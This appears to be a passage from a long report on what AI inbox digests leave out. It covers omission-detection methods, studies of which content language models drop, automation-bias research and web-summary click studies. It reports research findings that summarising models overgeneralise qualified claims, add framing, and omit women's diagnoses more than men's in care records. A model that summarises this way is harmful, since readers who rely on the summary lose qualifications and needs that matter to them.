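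A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. COVERAGE-TRACE averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the T tokens of the summary:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here S is the summary, X is the original source and X′ is the source with one fact changed. A large Δ suggests that the summary covers the fact, so the omission score is −Δ. Suppose a 20-token summary states the fact in one token, and changing the fact in the source lowers that token's probability from 50% to 5%. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, Δ is ln(10)/20, or about 0.12.

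The test set had 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, one with a particular fact and one without it. With up to three replacements for each fact, the AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825 on four open models, meaning that a random summary without its fact got a higher omission score than a random one with its fact about 76% to 83% of the time. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640, and an English adaptation of Oukelmoun and colleagues' method scored 0.501. When the researchers paired summaries with changes meant for other facts, the AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.55, so the method responds to the particular fact.

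It also responds to wording. A summary that copies a phrase from the source becomes less likely whenever that phrase changes in the source, even if the meaning stays the same. To correct for this, Karkehabadi and colleagues measured the effect of harmless rewordings and subtracted it. The AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The fairest comparison is with the scores from a single replacement, which ran from 0.713 to 0.779, although the adjusted test used 76 pairs rather than 80. Much of the apparent sensitivity to facts was therefore due to wording. An automated check also found defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, but removing them changed the main results very little.

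This weakness matters a lot for digests, which paraphrase heavily. The method could still help with vague lines. For example, changing the contract's deadline from 5 p.m. today to noon on Friday should barely affect the line "The lawyers sent an update on the contract", which would expose the missing deadline. The method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 on 20 pairs, but failed in one case where the summary had replaced "two years" with "several years".

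Running it on a whole inbox would be laborious. Scoring the original and three replacements for each of 300 facts would take 901 scorings. The tests also limited each source to 3,500 characters, or about seven messages of 80 words. Because Δ is an average, changing one fact affects it a tenth as much in a 200-token digest as in a 20-token line, so it makes sense to score each line separately.

COVERAGE-TRACE doesn't choose which facts to test. A trivial fact that the digest rightly leaves out gets the same kind of score as an omitted deadline, so the method could replace only the coverage step in a system like OmitEHR.

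### A judge with the same blind spots

Most of these detectors use a language model to judge importance, coverage or both. If the judge shares the digest model's blind spots, it will miss the same items. Suppose a digest omits 10% of important items. If the judge catches 80% of those omissions, 2% of important items go undetected. If it overlooks half of the omissions because of shared blind spots and catches 80% of the other half, 6% go undetected.

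Omissions are hard to detect partly because models have trouble noticing what is missing, and switching to another company's model doesn't solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family for its main tests. When the researchers repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model, it picked out the flawed note in 95% and 96% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 55% and 68% of pairs with omissions.

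The judge might also share the digest model's opinion of what matters. That study can't settle whether it does, because the researchers deliberately removed facts from the notes, so the gaps didn't reflect any model's judgment of importance. Their other results suggest that models' opinions are less uniform than this objection assumes. When two successive models from one family graded the severity of the same details, their kappa was only 0.18, though other research finds more agreement between models. With a written rubric, models from two different families reached 0.66. A rubric makes judges more consistent, but every judge using it will miss whatever it leaves out.

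The studies vary in how well they guard against the judge missing the same things as the model that wrote the summary. Schumacher and colleagues compared eight models using GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4's own summaries averaged the fewest omissions, 3.7 against 4.0 for GPT-4o. They acknowledge that the choice of judge may explain that small lead. OmitEHR learns from doctors which information matters, but in the blinded review Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the summaries and checked what they covered. Dejl and colleagues used evaluators built on models from OpenAI and Meta. Both ranked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b first and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 last, so it is unlikely that gpt-oss-120b came first only because an OpenAI model was judging.

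For a digest, the judge should come from a different developer than the model that wrote it, and should list the important facts before it receives the digest. The judge should also retrieve the messages separately, because if Livain's agent had passed its search results to a judge, the judge would never have received message 28 either. A person should also read a random sample of the unseen messages from time to time, because two models from different developers can make the same mistake.

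## What language models tend to leave out

If a model's omissions were random, running a digest twice would recover most of them. A model with a 10% chance of omitting any given important item would omit it from both runs only 1% of the time. If omissions follow a pattern, a second run will mostly repeat them, and a model from another developer may too.

### Which content survives in a short summary

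*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* examined what models drop as their summaries get shorter. The researchers had 13 models summarize documents in up to 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, on the assumption that a model drops the least important content first. The models included GPT-4o, Mixtral, OLMo and several versions of Llama, all since superseded. The documents were 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts averaging nearly 11,000 words.

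To measure what information the summaries kept, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that summaries of each kind of document typically answer, such as "What is the main outcome or effect observed?" After merging duplicates, they had 10 to 21 questions for each kind. Another model answered every question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. A question's score is the share of those claims that the summary supports.

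Even 10-word summaries of the trial abstracts kept the study's focus and the condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts discussed adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts covered them consistently, so the models were not simply keeping whatever is common in a genre.

Each model summarized each document five times at each length. The researchers measured agreement on which claims to include with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Two runs of the same model scored about 0.80 on trial abstracts and 0.75 on the other documents. Each model's ranking of which questions to favor barely changed between runs (average correlation 0.98). A low randomness setting probably made the runs more consistent, but the omissions were clearly not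 random. Models from different developers also largely agreed, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with other models.

Eighteen experts then rated how important it was for a summary to answer each question. Three doctors rated the questions about trials, and five people rated each of the other sets. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The middle column covers the models with separately published figures.

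| Documents | Experts with one another | Models' summaries with experts | Random summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Trial abstracts | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

The models averaged 0.24 overall, hardly better than the 0.22 for a baseline that selected content at random, but results varied widely by kind of document. On meeting transcripts, which most resemble what goes into a work digest, four models matched the experts almost as well as the experts matched one another, though that result rests on only ten questions. On trial abstracts, the doctors agreed fairly well among themselves, but most of the models did no better than random selection.

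Some of the researchers' examples show where models and experts part. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Content | Presence in models' summaries | Models' stated rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial's statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Comparison between a trial's groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| A trial's implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Broader context of an astrophysics study | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
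| Limitations of an astrophysics study | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The models kept the recommendations but left out the numbers the doctors wanted. One doctor commented that readers should decide for themselves what a trial implies. A digest written the same way would report a colleague's proposal without the figures behind it.

The stated ratings come from asking the models how important each question was. On average, a model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with what its summaries contained, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Asking a digest's model what it tends to leave out is therefore a poor way to find out. The ratings may still be useful, because GPT-4o's matched the experts' at about 0.49 across the three kinds of scientific text, compared with 0.25 for its summaries. A model might choose better if it rated the items first and wrote the summary from the ratings,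 but the researchers did not test this.

GPT-4o wrote the questions from models' summaries, so, like TREC's pooled answer keys, they can't reveal content that every model leaves out. The experts also rated kinds of content in general instead of writing summaries, and what people call important may differ from what they would include.

### Where an item sits in the source

Software has to give messages to a model in some order, and that order could affect which ones the summary includes. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) looked for a preference for early text in summaries of 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3 Mini. They cut each source into thirds and compared the meaning of each third with the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the similarity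 score for the opening third was more than 0.05 higher than the score for the middle third, where 1 is a perfect match.

About one interview summary in 17 favored the opening over the middle. Some of those summaries may be perfectly good, because interviews often introduce their subject at the start and a summary should resemble that introduction. The researchers don't report how often summaries favored the middle by the same margin. When they instructed Llama 3 8B not to omit any portion of the text, the share of review summaries that favored the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

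Reordering the same text is a better test of whether position matters. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion: one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model summarized each set in all six possible orders. Its summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, and position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. Ma found no reliable effect on word overlap or factual consistency, so the preference was real but modest, and the study doesn't show that any particular fact was left out.

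*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, found even less effect from article order. Putting the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first typically changed a word-overlap score by less than 0.02. However, that score compares the output with a reference summary, so it would reveal a worse summary more readily than one that leaned toward the first article.

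Recent models can find a fact almost anywhere in their input when told what to look for. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed a document containing the answer to a question at five different positions among 20 documents. In English, accuracy varied between the best and worst positions by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. But a model writing a digest has to pick out what matters without being given a question.

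When recent models have to choose what to include, they seem to favor endings. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia, using another model to match each sentence to the chapters it described. On a scale from 0 for the start of a novel to 1 for the end, the human-written sentences averaged 0.54, while those of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.57. Larger models favored endings more, as did models given the full text and not just the title.

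The best models didn't necessarily leave more out than people did. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% of chapters and Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24%, compared with 22% for the human summaries, although GPT 5.4 wrote longer summaries than the humans. An inbox has no plot, so a preference for endings may not carry over to it. The part of the input that models favor differs between tasks, so a developer can't correct for it by always putting the newest messages first. Summarizing the same inbox in several shuffled orders would show whether order changes the selection.

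### Changes of tone and framing

Selection can also change the impression a text gives. Alessa and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. For reviews, the rate ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3 Mini.

Most of these changes were to or from neutral. No more than 4% of any model's summaries of either kind of text switched from positive to negative or the other way. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. Some changes are defensible. For example, one reviewer praised a tablet's apps and price before deciding to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary focused on the faults, which moved the label from neutral to negative.

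*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles from 27 systems, including BART, GPT-4, Claude and Llama models. It counted a summary as framed if it pushed one interpretation of events through emphasis, omission or loaded wording. In one case, the human summary reported a study's finding that sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary described "a growing scandal" over meat products that contain animals. It left out which animals, and that the news came from a study.

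Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert then labeled 320 summaries, consulting a second expert on doubtful ones, and the researchers used those labels to correct the votes:

framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

By this measure, the human summaries framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many did so on health and science. Models further trained on BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions, so training can change how often models frame stories.

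The correction can't produce a rate below 16.3% or above 77.8%, and it assumes that the three voting models make the same mistakes on human summaries as on each system's. Framed texts were also longer on average. The results support the claim that capable models often add a slant to short news summaries, but they don't show how much of the slant comes from omission and how much from word choice.

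### Missing qualifiers

Language models most clearly tend to leave out the words that limit a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes: dropping a limit on who a finding applies to, turning the past tense into the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were on certain treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes.

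The table shows how often six of the newer models introduced a broader claim when summarizing 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

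Given the simple request, these models narrowed a claim in only 2% to 5% of summaries. Careless but unbiased summarizing would produce errors in both directions, so this imbalance is strong evidence of bias. Forbidding inaccuracies made the bias worse in every model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For 100 full medical articles, summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad claim as summaries that experts wrote for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. But this figure overstates the harm, because a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as a broader claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified such changes.

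They suggest that training may be to blame, because the people who rate models' answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. In a follow-up with newer models, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Laypeople considered such unqualified claims more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. This may be another cause, since a model that rates unqualified claims highly may be more likely to write them. The follow-up did not test summaries, so it doesn't show whether the newer models drop fewer qualifiers.

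When summarizing email, a model with the same tendency would shorten "We can ship on Friday if you sign today" to the misleading "They can ship on Friday."

### The same needs in a man's and a woman's record

A model can also treat identical facts differently depending on who they are about. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used Llama 3 to create gender-swapped copies of social workers' notes on 617 older people in London. Four models then summarized both versions at six length settings. Because the two versions were otherwise the same, any consistent difference between their summaries came from the summarizing model.

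The 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma used words about physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, a gap of about 5%. The gap for words about mental health was 8%. The model used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

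A model could produce such a difference by leaving out a woman's diagnoses or by inventing some for the man. Rickman searched the notes and all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any model had added a diagnosis, so omission explains most of the gap. Gemma also opened women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes" far more often than men's, and these phrases use up space when the length is limited.

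Meta's Llama 3 8B showed no significant difference between men and women on any of Rickman's measures, so the bias comes from particular models and is not an inevitable result of summarizing. A care manager who read only Gemma's version of one record couldn't have detected the bias, because the missing diagnoses are obvious only when that version is compared with the other.

### When many digests share one model

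None of these studies used a personal inbox. Most gave a model one document at a time, and none had it choose among a hundred unrelated messages for a particular reader. Most of the models are out of date, and the 2026 studies do not repeat the comparison with experts, the count of dropped qualifiers or the test on care records. The evidence makes it likely that a digest's omissions follow a pattern, but it doesn't show what today's digests omit.

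A pattern matters more when many people use the same model. Suppose two colleagues receive the same important message, and each one's digest has a 20% chance of omitting it. The chance that both miss it depends on how closely the two digests' choices agree:

chance that both miss it = q² + r × q(1 − q)

Here q is the chance of an omission, and r is the correlation between the two digests' choices. If the choices are unrelated, r is 0 and both colleagues miss the message 4% of the time. If r is 0.75, roughly the agreement between two runs of one model in the salience study, both miss it 16% of the time. Each person's digest is equally good in both cases, but in the second, a colleague is much less likely to catch what it missed.

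The true value of r could be lower than 0.75, because that figure includes agreement on leaving out trivial details, which does no harm, and because digests that draw on different personal information should differ in what they leave out. Using products from different companies may help less than people expect, since models from different developers largely kept the same things.

Shared priorities also make a message more likely to reach either all of its recipients or none of them. Imagine that a manufacturer emails 100 customers about a safety recall, in a message that looks like marketing. If each customer's digest has an independent 20% chance of omitting it, about 80 customers will learn of the recall from their digests. If the digests either all include it or all omit it, there is an 80% chance that everyone learns of it and a 20% chance that no one does. The average is the same, but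 if every digest omits the recall, no customer is left to warn the others. This can happen even if no one intends the omission or benefits from it.

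## Why readers trust what a digest does not mention

How much harm an omission does depends on how far readers treat a digest's silence as proof that nothing else needs them.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished trusting a system when it gives no warning from trusting the warnings it gives. In an early experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator, and their behavior suggested that trust in a warning system has these two dimensions. Meyer calls them reliance and compliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting on a warning. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explain reliance as taking no action because the system indicates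 that things are OK.

A café owner complies with a digest when they read that a job candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m. and call the candidate. The owner relies on the digest when they don't open the inbox because the digest mentions no complaints. Too much compliance leads people to act on things the digest made up, while too much reliance leads them to miss what it left out.

Compliance tends to correct itself, because someone who walks to a gate that the digest invented will find out within minutes and read the next line about a gate more carefully. Reliance on silence is rarely corrected this way. A digest that mentions no complaint also looks the same whether no customer complained or the software missed the complaint. Anthropic's promise that Duet will send a message only when something needs attention encourages people to assume that nobody complained.

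### Events missed when a computer gave no alert

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the errors people can make when they take an automated aid's silence to mean that nothing needs their attention. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response.

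According to Skitka's final report on the project, in *Automation*, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, gave a wrong instruction on six and gave none on the other six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could miss events and told them that the gauges were always accurate.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and the students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports these results as 41% and 3%. The gap is probably a little exaggerated, because the six events seem to have been easy to score well on. Any response to them counted as noticing, even a wrong one, and the unaided students responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events.

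The students underrated the computer aid. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed 81% on average. They expected it to miss about one event in five, but still didn't watch the gauges closely enough to catch the ones it missed. So a person can rely on a system's silence without believing that the system is complete, and a reader who agrees that a digest misses things may still not open the inbox.

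Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts and put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon offer another explanation, that people know the aid is imperfect and rely on it deliberately to save their attention for something else. The experiment gives that idea little support, since the aided students were no better at staying on target and found the work just as difficult. But people do seem to rely on automation more when they are busy. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

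Alberdi and colleagues dislike the word "complacency" because it blames the user. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays and leaves the decision to the radiologist. The software reduced errors for some radiologists on some cases and increased them for others, and the increases could occur even when people said they distrusted it. The researchers suggest that radiologists might stop searching early, demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on an unmarked area, or spend so much time on false alarms that they have too little left for a full search.

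All three could affect someone who reads a digest and then skims the inbox. A vaguely worded email from an unfamiliar lawyer is easier to overlook when the digest has left it out, and reading four lines of newsletters leaves the reader with less patience for the skim.

The 41% figure itself doesn't apply to email. The students could see their gauges the whole time, which should have made it easier to notice what the aid missed, whereas a digest reader has to open another program to check. But a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, and most emails can still be answered long after that.

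### What to infer from silence

Suppose a customer complaint arrives on 30% of days, and the digest reports it 40% of the time and never invents one. Over 1,000 days, 300 complaints arrive, and the digest reports 120 and omits 180. It also reports no complaint on the 700 days without one, so a complaint arrived on 180 of the 880 days when the digest reported none, or about 20%.

In general, if p is the chance of an event and r is the digest's recall for events of that kind:

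chance that it happened, given silence = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

| How often the event occurs | Recall of 40% | Recall of 67% | Recall of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of days | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| 5% of days | 3% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 1% of days | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

When the digest doesn't mention a complaint, the reader in the example should lower their estimate of the chance that there was one from 30% to 20%. The omission is only weak evidence, and a reader who assumes there was no complaint will be wrong on one such day in five.

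The chance of a missed alert in the bottom row is low mainly because fraud alerts are rare. If a bank sends one on 1% of days and a digest with 40% recall doesn't mention one, the chance that the bank sent one that day is 0.6%, but it was only 1% before the reader opened the digest. A digest that never reported fraud alerts would still be correct on 99 days out of 100. Readers can easily give a digest credit for days when there was no alert to report.

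Whether to check the inbox also depends on how much harm an omission would do. If learning of a complaint late does 50 units of harm, the expected harm from complaints on a morning when the digest mentions none is about 10 units. If missing a fraud alert does 80 units of harm, the expected harm from missed alerts that morning is about half a unit. One look through the inbox covers both, along with anything else the digest might have omitted, so the reader should compare the effort of looking with the total expected harm.

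A reader needs r to do this calculation, and preferably a separate r for each kind of message. No digest product described so far publishes a value for r, so most readers will estimate it from experience.

### Why experience misleads

The example digest shows four of the six important messages. Over 30 mornings like that one, it would show 120 important items and miss 60, for a recall of 67%. The reader sees all 120 items it shows. If they later discover one in ten of the misses, perhaps because somebody phones to ask why they haven't replied, the digest will appear to have caught 120 of 126 important items, or 95%.

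If d is the share of misses that the reader eventually discovers:

apparent recall = r / (r + d(1 − r))

| True recall | Apparent recall if the reader discovers every miss | Half of them | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 87% |
| 67% | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Readers also underestimate how much better a good digest is than a bad one. The top and bottom rows differ by 50 percentage points in true recall, but a reader who discovers one miss in ten would see a difference of only 12 points. Someone who tries two products for a month each and chooses the one that seemed more complete could easily end up with the worse one.

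Readers' estimates of recall also rise as they check less. A new user who still goes through the inbox might discover half of the misses and put recall at 80%. That seems good enough, so they check less, discover only one miss in ten, and conclude that the digest has improved to 95%, even though the software hasn't changed. Skitka's students, by contrast, underrated their aid, perhaps because they could see many of its failures on the gauges in front of them.

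One reasonable objection to this calculation is that readers don't discover misses at random. A harmful miss is more likely to be discovered because somebody will be angry about it. A reader who weighs the six discovered misses by the harm they did might therefore judge the digest more accurately than the 95% suggests. But the reader learns about them only after the contract has lapsed, and some harmful misses are never discovered. If an editor invites two people to write an article and one doesn't answer because the digest left out the invitation, the editor will probably just use the other.

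In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes this change in habits. Each morning, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet summarize the news and Siegler's inbox. At first Siegler didn't trust the agents and kept checking the inbox too. A few months later, Siegler reports being "okay with giving up the controls", largely because the agents are so good at picking out what matters.

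Readers may well be right to trust their digests. Siegler checked at first, and anyone who gets three digests of the same inbox can catch some omissions by comparing them. But once a reader stops checking, knowing of no omissions is very weak evidence that there are few.

Siegler also rejects every reply the agents draft, partly because Siegler wants to know what they are telling people in Siegler's name. Siegler scrutinizes what the agents write but trusts them to decide which messages to ignore. This is one columnist's account of a few months, and someone who tests assistants isn't a typical user, but Meyer described the same split between the two kinds of trust.

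### How often people look behind a summary

Most of the evidence on whether people check AI summaries comes from web search, and much of it counts clicks on cited sources. Reading a cited source can reveal a fabrication but rarely an omission. Clicking on the ordinary search results below a summary is more like opening the inbox, because those results include pages the summary didn't use.

In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 people. Most participants researched a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, using either AI summaries or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. According to Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026), those who used summaries spent less time learning, reported learning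 fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. This also happened in an experiment with 1,979 people in which both groups got the same facts, either in a summary or across a set of linked websites. The summary format itself therefore seems to reduce effort.

In another experiment, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four opened any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to look into the original sources. The participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so people with more at stake might check more often. Melumad also considers AI models fine for quick factual questions, which many lines in a digest answer.

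Browsing records show what people do when nobody has set them a task. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
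| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These figures alone don't prove that the summaries caused the differences, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search, such as questions. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits. The researchers collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

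A randomized experiment found that AI summaries cause people to click on fewer ordinary search results. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that would have produced a summary, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for those who didn't, a drop of 38%. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8% and report that links inside the summaries supplied only about 8% of all clicks. Most of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, and a digest is in the same position for someone who reads it before anything else.

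People looked at far fewer sources with the summaries but rated their search experience about the same. Publishers can read the similar ratings as evidence that the summaries add little. For digests, they are a warning that satisfaction surveys can miss a large drop in how many sources people look at.

People looking for sources, and not just an answer, may behave differently. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 30 social scientists and social science students searched a research database twice, once with an AI summary of the top five results and once without. They opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it, but in such a small group the difference could easily be due to chance. The page showed about half of each summary until the user expanded it, which participants did only about once per ten-minute task, so they could easily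 miss anything in the second half.

Schott and colleagues had also checked ten summaries from the same model, GPT-4o mini. Two left out at least one of the five search results, although the instructions required the model to mention all five. In the database, an omitted result still appeared directly below the summary, but digest readers don't have the omitted items in front of them.

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about their trust in unchecked summaries, which click counts can't measure. They built CoSLR, a system that helps researchers search for studies and write a review of them, and that requires the user's approval at three points. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two gave a high rating of 4 or 5, 22 were neutral, and 19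 gave a low rating.

About a third of participants reported high trust in text they had barely had time to test, but nearly as many reported low trust. About 70% wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand. The researchers point out that the ratings don't show that anyone would skip a check, and that some people may have taken "additional" to mean beyond the three required approvals. The study also didn't measure how good CoSLR's summaries were, so it can't show whether the 22 relied on them too much.

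### The case for relying on a digest

People who read their own email miss things too. They skim, get interrupted, and forget messages they meant to answer. A digest with a recall of 67% would be an improvement for someone who catches only half of what matters when scrolling through 100 messages on a phone. It is fairer to compare the digest with what that person would have noticed without it, in the time they would really have spent, than with a perfect reader. On that view, readers benefit by opening the inbox less often, so a low rate of checking doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

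Several of the studies do compare people with and without an aid or a summary, but few of them count what people missed:

| Source | Comparison with people who had no aid or summary | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Yes | Events missed and overall accuracy |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Yes | Errors in reading breast X-rays |
| Melumad and Yun | Yes | Effort, reported learning and quality of advice |
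| Agarwal and Sen | Yes | Clicks and reported search experience |
| Schott and colleagues | Yes | Clicks, workload and satisfaction |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Yes, but not randomized | Clicks and ended sessions |
| Islam and colleagues | No | Stated trust |
| Siegler | No | One person's impressions |

Only the first two studies measure the relevant kind of error, and neither involves email. Morrison and colleagues' study of Microsoft's briefing email had no comparison group.

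The flight experiment is often cited as a warning against automation, and the abstract of the 1999 article states that people without the aid outperformed those with it. But over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67, compared with 83.68 for the others. The aid made them much worse on the 12 events where it failed and moderately better on the 88 where it worked:

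| | Correct when the aid worked (88 events) | Correct when the aid failed (12 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 94% | 47% |
| Students without it | 82% | 99% |

These figures can be used to estimate how often the aid could fail before it did more harm than good. It gains about 13 percentage points on each event it handles correctly and loses about 52 on each one it doesn't, so it would break even at a failure rate of 13/(13 + 52), or about 20%. The actual rate was 12%. The estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a worse aid, but they might notice its failures and watch the gauges more.

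A digest that misses a third of important items is well past the 20% threshold, but the threshold for email could be much higher. The students without the aid had a few gauges and a map to watch, and they caught nearly everything the computer would have missed. People don't read 100 overnight messages that reliably, so a digest could miss more and still leave them better off.

The comparison should also account for which messages each method misses. Suppose a reader without a digest catches, on average, half of the important messages in the example inbox, and is no more likely to catch the serious ones than the minor ones. The digest's recall is higher, at 67%. But if each message is weighted by the harm of missing it, the reader still averages 50% while the digest scores 43%, because its two omissions were serious. If the reader is good at spotting serious messages, as most people probably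 are with messages from their own child's school, the digest falls further behind.

Relying on a digest can be sensible for some messages and a mistake for others in the same inbox. A digest helps most with things the reader tends to lose track of, like Horvitz's half-forgotten promise to write a paper. It can't improve the odds of noticing a message the reader would certainly have seen anyway, and it lowers those odds if the reader stops checking the inbox.

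## When selection becomes steering

Readers who stop checking the inbox let the software choose what they think about. If it consistently selects some subjects over others, readers' priorities could shift without their noticing. News researchers have studied this possibility since the mid-20th century, and they distinguish three things that people often group together as "bias".

### Gatekeeping, agenda-setting and framing

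Gatekeeping is deciding which items get through at all. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964) describes points in the flow of news that act as "gates", where an item may or may not pass. For a week in 1949, White studied how an American newspaper editor chose among the stories that news agencies sent. The editor used about a tenth of the copy, a share close to that of the example digest, which shows eight messages in a hundred. Roughly two-thirds of the rejections were for lack of space, and the rest were stories the editor considered unsuitable.

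Agenda-setting is an effect on the audience. *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing* (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, 2016) defines it as more coverage of an issue leading people to see the issue as more important.

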